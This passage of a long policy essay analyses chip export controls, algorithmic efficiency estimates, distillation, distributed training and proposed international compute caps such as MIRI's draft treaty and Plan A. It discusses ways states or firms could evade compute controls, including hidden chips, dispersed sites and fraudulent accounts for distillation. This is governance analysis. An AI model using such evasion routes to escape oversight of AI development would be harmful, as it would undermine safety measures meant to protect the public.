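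Critics argue that the controls push China to make its own chips. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that they have promoted self-reliance and led Chinese companies to find ways to make progress with less hardware, although it accepts that the controls have bought time. Jensen Huang and others make a commercial version of the argument, that the United States gives up revenue and the influence it gains when China depends on its chips. India provides some precedent, since its institutes built the Param computer after American conditions limited their use of a Cray.

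Events in 2026 give this view mixed support. Chinese chips were taking over the domestic market by August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But when Washington offered better chips, Beijing held most of them back, so looser controls may no longer be enough to keep China dependent on American chips. Huang's side could reasonably reply that China stopped trusting American suppliers because of the controls, but China had been spending heavily on its chip industry since well before 2022 and would probably have continued without them.

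Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment should affect Huawei in opposite ways. The chip controls remove Nvidia as a competitor, which has given Huawei customers it might not otherwise have won, but its manufacturers struggle to make enough chips for those customers without ASML's best machines. If the production estimates are even roughly right, the equipment controls have had the stronger effect so far. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* questioned in early 2025 whether that would last.

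*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the controls' real purpose is to limit access to advanced AI. By that standard, a growing Chinese chip industry would not by itself mean that the controls had failed. But their results are less impressive in AI than in chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors but put their AI models at parity with China's.

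The value of a temporary lead depends on what AI can do and how soon. Rhodium describes a disagreement over the effects of AI that helps build its own successors. If such AI soon gives the leading country a decisive advantage, a larger lead in 2027 could justify accepting a smaller one in 2030. If the effects come gradually, the size of China's chip industry in the 2030s matters more.

### Denying chips to a rival and capping everyone

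The controls test whether one group of countries can deny a rival most of the best chips while using them freely itself. So far they have limited Chinese companies' compute but have not prevented them from training strong models. These results are weak evidence about a compute cap that would apply to everyone, because American developers lose some sales and customers to export controls but keep their lead, whereas a cap would require them to stop training larger models.

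Some supporters of the controls hope that denying China chips will make it possible to slow AI development. Rhodium describes their argument that the United States can risk slowing its own developers only if China slows down too. That may be true, but a government that has spent years trying to catch up under an embargo also has good reason to reject a treaty that would leave it behind.

A cap could also tolerate much less smuggling than export controls can. The United States can lose a million chips and still have several times as much compute as China. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a million H100s in one place could complete a forbidden training run in about three hours at peak speed, so a small fraction of them would be enough to break the cap. Whoever enforced it would therefore need a register of nearly all large stocks of chips, including those that never cross a border.

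## How better algorithms and copied models reduce the compute needed

Chip controls limit how much computing power a country or company can get, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Developers find better ways to train models, and those who are behind can copy a finished model or train their own on its answers. Estimates of the yearly reduction from better methods range from about twofold to about twentyfold, so a government that relies on chip controls can predict only roughly how fast they will weaken.

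### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The obvious way to measure progress in algorithms is to take an old model and see how much compute it takes to match it with today's methods. Leading developers can do this but seldom publish the results. Outsiders have to compare published models, which usually differ in both compute and methods, and estimate how much each contributed to the difference in performance.

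Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues studied hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, or fallen close to threefold a year, and had fallen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But models with newer methods also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of method and size. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten.

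A newer estimate uses test scores instead of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared this way, through other models that took both. The researchers then related a model's capability, *C*, to the compute used to train it, *F*:

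*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with more compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, had enough data for this, and their average *k* was 0.168.

With that value, ten times as much compute raises a model's score by about 0.39. Among leading models, better methods and data alone raised the score by about 0.30 a year, the same gain as from using about six times as much compute. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year. The total improvement in leading models was 0.55 a year, so on these figures slightly more than half of the progress came from methods and data, and the rest from larger training runs.

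The sixfold figure is very uncertain, because a small change in *k* changes it a lot. The first two Llama generations give estimates of fivefold and fourfold a year, while the third gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, the estimates range from a factor of one (no progress) to fifty. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third generation's result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Sixfold is a sensible central guess, but a policy that works only if the true figure is close to six would be risky.

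The sixfold-a-year estimate also excludes "distilled" models, which learn partly from another model's outputs. A distilled model can look extremely efficient because its training compute does not include the compute used to train the other model. The estimate therefore applies to developers who train without distillation, and a developer who can use a stronger model's outputs may need even less compute.

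### Gains that appear only in large runs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain, but could not account for most of it in small models. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and a few other changes brought the total to about 76-fold.

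Much of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of training runs of different sizes. Before 2017, the leading language models used the LSTM, a design that works through a text one piece at a time. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, can process a whole passage at once during training. To reach the same accuracy as the LSTM, the transformer needed about an eighth of the compute in small runs, and about a twenty-ninth at a higher level of accuracy that took larger runs. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 implies a 352-fold advantage.

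Developers had also learned to better balance a model's size with the amount of text it trains on, and the gain from this also grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times by 2023, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Besiroglu, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 2.8-fold |
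| Ho and Denain, 2025 | Scores on many tests | About 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Gundlach, large runs | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach, very small runs | The same | About 1.3-fold |

The large-run figure is mostly extrapolation. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, far fewer than any leading model, and researchers have put less effort into making LSTMs work well at large scale than they have for transformers. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began using reinforcement learning heavily, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The broad finding is still plausible, and it counts against using one rate of progress for runs of every size.

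Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a law limiting the compute used in training runs could also slow the progress of algorithms. Developers would lose the gains that depend on scale, and they might never notice a new method whose benefits appear only in a large run. Slower progress would make the cap easier to maintain.

Relying on this would be a mistake, though, because the study's small runs used only around 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 can do in about ten seconds at peak speed. The 2023 budget at which the gains became so large was 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a year's work for one H100 at 40% of peak. A cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP is far above that budget, so it would allow all the gains in the study, and the transformer is already public. The cap would block only future methods that need even larger runs. Barnett's 2025 study of 36 innovations in training methods also found that developers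 could have made about half of them with no more than eight H100s.

A related dispute is over how much of the recent progress would continue if training runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate a guess at how a company calculates its yearly efficiency gain. Suppose it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model. The gain looks slightly more than threefold, but part of it comes from the larger run. If the company had used its new methods with only the 2025 budget, its old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5-fold.

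On these numbers, freezing the size of runs would reduce the yearly gain only modestly. The distortion is much larger in the MIT study because it compares a pre-2017 design with a modern one, at budgets that grew for years in between. Davidson's arithmetic seems right, but only the companies have the data to show how large the effect is, and he asks them to publish it.

A limit on the size of each run also does not restrict the many smaller experiments researchers use to test ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the speed of software progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If that is about right, a company that lost nine-tenths of its research compute but kept its researchers would still progress at about a third of its former speed. The exponents are assumptions, but losing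 research compute would slow progress under any model in which ideas need testing. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours regulating research compute.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its 2026 models

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese report on the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan attributes this to fast algorithmic progress. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

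A run of 10^26 FLOP is still far beyond a hobbyist. It would take about 8,000 H100s a year at 40% of peak speed and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour per chip. But that cost is small compared with Anthropic's compute spending. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

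Serving customers must account for a good part of that spending. Much of the rest goes on experiments, reinforcement learning and making training data, which is why Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The final training run is therefore only a small part of the cost of working out how to train the model. Competitors have a strong incentive to steal the methods because they could then avoid most of that cost.

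The 10^26 figure is the compute one company's models took, so it doesn't show how fast the requirement is falling. The word "most" also means that the strongest models may have used more. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov guessed in reply that Claude Fable 5, released in June, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods found since then would reduce this to about 10^26. If he is right, a model of that level still needs a large data centre, though that may soon change.

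California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. Given the disclosure, a threshold based on compute alone would miss some of the best models in the world. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes the company trains models more efficiently. Companies rarely ask for rules that would affect them most, which makes the figures easier to believe.

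Reinforcement learning makes total compute a worse guide to capability. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. A regulator who added up the FLOP would therefore have found almost the same total for both models.

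Such low-compute gains may not last, since Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. A method can also look like a much larger advance by one measure than by another. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, with no equal acceleration in measured capabilities.

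### Wider access and a higher frontier

Better algorithms widen access to a given capability and also raise the frontier, as Pilz, Heim and Brown described. The effect on access depends on the rate of progress. Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, matching that model three years from now would take about 300 H100s running for a year. At sixfold a year it would take 37, and at twentyfold it would take one.

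The last of these is hard to believe because it assumes that new methods help a run of 10^22 FLOP as much as one of 10^26, which the MIT study calls into question. Davidson gives the example of a technique that saves only about a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but three-quarters of it in a run of 10^25. Methods like that help the largest developers build more capable models but do little for someone with a few chips, so access probably spreads to the smallest actors more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

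This is not much of an obstacle for a company or government with a few thousand chips, because its training runs are large enough to benefit from most of what the leading developers discover. Controls that depend on the cost of training will therefore weaken first for medium-sized countries and companies, well before an individual can train a dangerous model at home.

### Training spread over many sites

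A developer with enough chips could avoid a conspicuous data centre by dividing the chips among many smaller buildings. This used to be impractical because the chips in a training run normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, it performed as well as ordinary training while exchanging about 500 times less data.

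The largest public training runs over the internet are still small. *Covenant-72B*, a technical report published in March 2026, describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The report calls this the largest run of its kind. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of one percent of a 10^26 FLOP run. If better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold a year, a run of that size could match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today after about three years.

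A government could do better than volunteers because it could install identical chips at every site and connect the sites with private cables. Ten sites with 700 H100s each could do nearly 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% of peak speed, or somewhat less if the slower connections between sites wasted time. Each site would be below the American limit on renting to Chinese companies. That rule counts linked sites together, but officials would first have to notice the link, which is harder when the sites communicate only occasionally.

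Spreading out the chips makes satellite images and power records less useful for finding a secret training run. It does not reduce the number of chips needed, so a register that tracks each chip from the factory would work about as well as before. Chips that smugglers have already removed from such tracking are a more serious problem.

### Published models and borrowed answers

Anyone who can download a trained model does not need the chips used to train it. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best models American companies sell. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later the model led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The lag is longer when measured against the leading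 companies' unreleased models, which are stronger than the ones they sell. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while its best released model scored 179.4.

Open-weight models, which lag the leading models by some months, undermine controls on training much faster than better algorithms do. After a year of sixfold algorithmic progress, someone who wants to train a model that matches an older one still needs a sixth of the original compute and the knowledge to use it. Someone who waits for a comparable open-weight model needs only the chips to run it, and can train it further for their own purposes with little compute. For a capability that is dangerous in anyone's hands, the date when a developer first releases an open-weight model with that capability may matter more than any estimate of algorithmic progress.

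A developer can also learn from a model it cannot download by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that distillation can give a smaller model most of the benefit of a larger one's training without repeating that training. It trained the same 32-billion-weight model in two ways. After reinforcement learning alone, the model solved 47% of the problems from an American school mathematics competition. After training on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, it solved 72.6%.

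Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so that model's owner has some control. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company can close such accounts when it finds them, but a customer collecting answers to train a model looks much like any other. Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, because the new model mostly learns what the stronger one can already do.

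This dependence is one reason some researchers think the United States could slow its own developers without handing the lead to China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal. That would probably slow them somewhat, but the effect would shrink as they got better at finding their own methods. Chinese developers also already publish strong models that others can learn from.

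### Government controls on models and methods

Governments have started to apply export controls to the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order worked because customers used the models on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Anthropic could switch off access for everyone. If Anthropic had published the weights, the department could have punished the company but could not have recalled the models, just as prosecutors could not recall PGP.

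On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and give other open-source exports a simpler licence.

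The exemption is partly pragmatic, and it also suits Chinese companies that win foreign users by giving their models away. But the draft still requires a simplified licence. If it keeps this provision, the government could in principle stop a new model before its developer publishes it, which is the only point at which a control on open weights can do much.

Methods are harder to control than weights, because a researcher can carry the main idea to a new employer without copying anything. Secrecy still seems to give some advantage, if McCandlish is right that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. The proposal *AI 2040: Plan A* would deliberately give up that advantage by making algorithmic advances public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to use them. But the less compute a frontier model needs, the easier it becomes to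 run a secret project with those published methods, as a reply to backslashN points out.

### What resembles uranium and what resembles encryption software

| Part of AI | Closest comparison | What a government can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of AI chips | Enrichment plants | Manufacture, sale and location |
| A few chips to run a model | Ordinary computers in the 1990s | Very little |
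| Unpublished methods | Centrifuge designs | Access and staff, for a limited time |
| Published methods | Published cryptography | Almost nothing |
| Weights on a company's servers | A secret document | Access, until someone leaks or steals a copy |
| Published weights | PGP | Almost nothing |

Only large stocks of chips are much like nuclear material, and enrichment plants are a closer comparison because the number of chips needed for a given result keeps falling. Chips are still hard to replace for training the next frontier model, since open weights and distillation mostly help developers reach a level that someone else has already passed.

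Training a model takes a lot of compute, but once the training run ends, the model can be copied. Whether others get a copy then depends on one company's security and on whether that company publishes the weights. A country that wants to keep a dangerous capability scarce therefore has to control the training run or protect the weights, and it needs every other country able to train such a model to do the same.

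## Proposals for a falling compute cap

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for a worldwide limit on the compute used in any training run, which governments would lower as algorithms improved. In November 2025 four MIRI researchers, including Barnett, turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could well cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops its development everywhere, possibly for decades. They accept that neither government was willing to do this at the time.

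### What the draft treaty would limit

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared sites open to inspection |

The treaty would ban training runs of a size that developers were already carrying out. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of those models and cannot recall them, but the stricter limit on further training would stop people from making the models much more capable.

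A developer who wanted to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in a training run would have to let officials examine all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

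MIRI set its limit at 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It expects governments to find a site with 100,000 chips easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily. It is unsure about 1,000 and thinks the search could become quite difficult below 100. The limit is therefore in the range where MIRI thinks sites could be hard to find, the opposite of what Goodman and colleagues advised for supercomputers. MIRI says the limit might have to fall further, to eight.

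Larger clusters could keep running existing models under inspection. A talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, since it lets countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear power. Letting these clusters run makes the compute treaty easier to accept but also easier to break, because a country that left would still have its chips. If governments instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, MIRI thinks a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild.

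MIRI also judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously able to speed up AI research much, so it saw little danger in letting people run them. A government signing the treaty now could not assume the same of today's models.

### Who would lower the cap

The draft has no schedule for lowering the cap. The head of the technical body could change the FLOP thresholds or the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

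This procedure is slow relative to the pace of progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it halves every seven and a half months, and if it falls sixfold, it halves in less than five. The two governments would have to agree on new numbers more than once a year to keep the cap within a factor of two of its original strictness. In the 1990s the United States left its main supercomputer threshold unchanged for three and a half years. At the threefold rate, a compute cap left unchanged for that long would become 47 times too loose.

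The proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP has already loosened in effect. After thirteen months of threefold yearly progress, training with 10^24 FLOP achieves what took 3.3 × 10^24 when MIRI published the draft, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. A fixed cap can change only if both governments agree, so an automatic yearly cut that continues unless both agree to stop it would suit the problem better.

### How long a cap could hold

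The two computers compared below would both escape monitoring under the treaty. One is a cluster of exactly 16 H100s and the other is a single RTX 4090, the gaming card with about a third of an H100's speed. If each runs all year at 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the cluster does

16 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

and the gaming card does about 4 × 10^21. The number of years before a capability comes within reach is

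*t* = log(*R* ÷ *C*) ÷ log *g*

where *R* is the compute the capability needs now, *C* is what the computer can do in a year and *g* is the yearly gain from better algorithms. For a capability that now needs 10^24 FLOP, *R* ÷ *C* is 5 for the cluster, so threefold progress takes log 5 ÷ log 3, or about a year and a half. If research slows to half speed, the time doubles.

| Speed of research | 16 H100s, threefold | 16 H100s, sixfold | Gaming card, threefold | Gaming card, sixfold |
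|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Half | 3 years | 1.8 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| One tenth | 15 years | 9 years | 50 years | 31 years |

The training run would then take another year. A patient group could also ignore progress and run 16 H100s for five years, which would reach 10^24 FLOP on these assumptions. MIRI estimates two years because it assumes less precise 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed.

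A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would come within reach of the cluster in 5.7 years if the compute it needs falls threefold each year, and in 3.5 years if it falls sixfold. The gaming card would take 9.2 and 5.7 years. The estimates for the card are less believable than those for the cluster and are probably too short, because the card has little memory and many of the best methods save less compute in small runs.

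A regulator could respond by shrinking the permitted cluster as fast as algorithms improve. A limit of sixteen H100s, which are about as fast as 48 gaming cards, would fall to a single gaming card in three and a half years if it shrank threefold a year, and in just over two years if it shrank sixfold. MIRI's main argument for going beyond a cap on compute is that consumer machines will eventually become dangerous if algorithms keep improving. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those machines, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

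The table shows that the speed of research matters far more than the exact starting point. A limit on hardware would itself slow research somewhat, because researchers need compute for experiments. A calculation posted on LessWrong used a forecasting model of AI progress to estimate the effect of stopping all growth in compute at the start of 2027. In the model, algorithms improved at roughly half speed on average over the next twelve years, and AI that can automate coding arrived in 2039 instead of 2030. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delayed it by only about a year. The model rests on many guesses, but the much shorter delay from a later stop is plausible, because by 2029 developers would already have most of the compute they needed.

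Slowing research to a tenth of its speed would require direct restrictions, and nobody knows whether they would slow it that much. Hardware would also have to stop improving. The price of a given amount of computing power falls about 30% a year, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If that also applied to gaming cards, the fifty years in the bottom row would shrink to about twelve for anyone who kept buying a new card at the same price.

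### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's draft would therefore restrict research into better training methods, better AI chips and ways to make them, and methods for spreading training over many sites. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

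MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea but gives three reasons for doing it here. The first is the steady threefold yearly gain. The second is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years' progress at once. The third is that a quite different approach to AI might need very little compute, and then a register of chips would give no warning.

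People disagree about how often such jumps happen. A comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that few sudden improvements have worked with far less compute than the leading developers use. That is somewhat reassuring, but a treaty meant to last for decades has to survive even rare jumps.

To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. It also proposes incentives, citing a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Inspectors checking the code for monitored training runs might also notice an unfamiliar method, which would be evidence of secret research.

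The treaty's ban on research would be much harder to enforce than its limits on chips. Barnett's earlier study of training innovations suggests that the clusters the treaty leaves unmonitored are large enough for much of the banned research. Permitted research is also a problem, because a chemist who finds a more efficient way to train a model of proteins may have found a more efficient way to train a language model without realizing it.

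Secret research would still be less productive than open research, because researchers could not easily recruit colleagues, publish for credit or raise money for large experiments. Even a widely evaded ban could therefore slow progress enough to move a cap from the top row of the table towards the bottom.

### Plan A's rising ceiling

The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. The new scenario recommends a different treaty, Plan A, under which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Unlike MIRI's proposal, which would hold AI near its present level, Plan A lets capabilities rise gradually under a common ceiling so that safety research has time to keep up.

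The hardware rules are similar to MIRI's. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish the size of their runs and let others verify the code they were using. Eventually the chips would contain a mechanism that let either the United States or China halt them.

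Astral Codex Ten compares this to the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register but go unnoticed by most other people. The comparison is fair for chips as expensive as the H100 but less helpful for consumer machines, which are the hard case for any cap that has to last.

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which even the Chinese government could hardly do in secret. But very fast economic growth could lead factories to make far more consumer devices. If production approached about twice its current level, Plan A would limit it with tradeable permits, redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or both. At present growth rates, production would not reach that level until the mid-2030s.

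This answer deals with growth in the number of devices, but better algorithms have the same effect. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for five years, matching one of today's frontier models would take 0.02–0.04% of phones and computers instead of 5–10%. That is probably still more than a million machines, and linking them would be very inefficient, but a government could no longer rule out such an attempt on scale alone. Redesigned chips would help only with devices sold after the change.

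Plan A therefore also depends on slowing algorithmic progress, but its approach is very different from MIRI's. It would require companies to publish their methods, which would let any company with the same compute build a comparable model. It projects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. It would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for openness on the grounds that "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that."

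One critic, replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement, argued that advanced AI knowledge should go only to researchers with a security clearance and that sharing it should be a serious crime, because free publication makes a field advance quickly. A defender of the plan answered that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories and both learned a very efficient method. Even if they kept the method from everyone else, each government could run it in secret, and neither could be sure that the other had not.

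Hidden chips also matter more under a stricter treaty. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little if the declared projects were far larger and still growing, but it might take the lead if everyone else had stopped. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that its team had different intuitions about such projects and remains substantially uncertain about them.

One commenter preferred to restrict the compute supply heavily and let research continue more slowly as a result. They thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That is longer than most of the half-speed estimates above, but those concern capabilities that already exist. If superintelligence needs much more compute than today's models, 15 years is plausible. Thirty years seems hard to reach without also restricting research.

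### How invasive the controls would have to become

Adam Scholl wrote in a 2026 LessWrong post that it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. For now, AI training is so inefficient that controls about as light as the IAEA's, such as a ban on AI data centres or powerful chips, might seriously slow progress, and Scholl wants governments to use that opportunity. But Scholl expects someone to build superintelligence eventually unless the controls become drastically more costly or invasive than the IAEA's.

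People who think a laptop could one day train a powerful AI often cite the human brain, which learns from far less data than an AI model does. One commenter objected that evolution had done much of the brain's learning in advance, so a laptop starting from nothing might need far more computing. Another estimated that a future laptop could perform perhaps 10^15 operations a second, compared with 10^20 for a large AI cluster in 2026. Threefold progress each year would close that 100,000-fold gap in about ten and a half years.

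The main reply to Scholl was that society would have more than a century, because it could stop improving algorithms and chips long before laptops became dangerous. The commenter who made this argument was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment in the research would be enough, without policing individuals. In the meantime, governments could require that AI chips costing more than about $1,000 run only approved programs. iPhones and games consoles already have this restriction, and few people find it oppressive.

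A 100,000-fold gap would last a century only if algorithms improved at about a tenth of the threefold rate and chips almost completely stopped improving.

The same commenter claimed that the IAEA had heavily curtailed research into cheaper nuclear weapons, and that AI could follow this example. This overstates the IAEA's role, because national secrecy laws are what restrict weapons research, and enrichment kept getting cheaper throughout the years of IAEA inspection.

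Another participant pointed to laser enrichment, where basic research is largely unrestricted until somebody applies it to uranium. In the 1980s, this participant's doctoral adviser wrote a book chapter on laser methods that did not mention the danger. Nobody has proved that a very cheap laser method is impossible.

The defender of lighter controls accepted this description and wanted the same arrangement for AI. The authorities would leave alone a computer scientist doing related work but visit one who tried to publish a method that doubled training performance. That should deter most large investors, at least within one country. A sceptic replied that it might do much less to slow the underlying ideas, and that governments would then see fewer of the alarming demonstrations that might prompt them to act.

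The laser comparison also leaves out that nuclear controls can target the raw material. If someone invented a cheap way to enrich uranium in a basement, governments could still try to control the uranium, whereas a very efficient way to train AI would leave them only ordinary computers to control.

Much of the disagreement was about where important ideas come from. Nick Tarleton expected that researchers could find a much more efficient kind of AI through theory alone, in which case cutting off investment would not stop them. Tarleton also distinguished between two versions of the laptop claim. A method that runs on one computer might be discovered only after years of expensive experiments elsewhere, or someone might discover it without them. Ending industrial investment would block the first route, but only much closer control of individuals could block the second.

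The evidence so far mostly supports the first version, since the largest gains in the MIT study of algorithms appeared only in large runs. But those gains came within the present approach to AI, so they are weak evidence about a new one.

Tarleton pointed out that a rule allowing only approved programs would restrict far more people than nuclear controls do, and that no law requires phones to work this way. Buyers who dislike the restriction on phones can choose another device. Tarleton conceded that little would change in practice if unrestricted ordinary processors stayed on sale, but this holds only while those processors are too weak to matter.

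Both sides agreed that social stigma could reduce the need for enforcement. Few people want to design better nuclear weapons in their spare time, and a talented physicist who did would get little admiration. One participant imagined AI researchers facing similar stigma, including student protests, hostile colleagues and funding cuts. If a government had enough public support to pass strict controls, some of this stigma would probably exist already, and it would keep talent and money away from the research without surveillance.

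A sceptic doubted that stigma would be enough. Hardly anyone believes that starting a pandemic is a good idea, but many intelligent people sincerely believe that superintelligence would be wonderful and the risks small. The stigma would also have to persist in every country with capable researchers, including those where AI is a source of national pride. It could plausibly drive away most of the field's money and staff, as supporters of lighter controls hope, but a small group that thought it was saving the world might carry on.

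## Why some controls lasted and others did not

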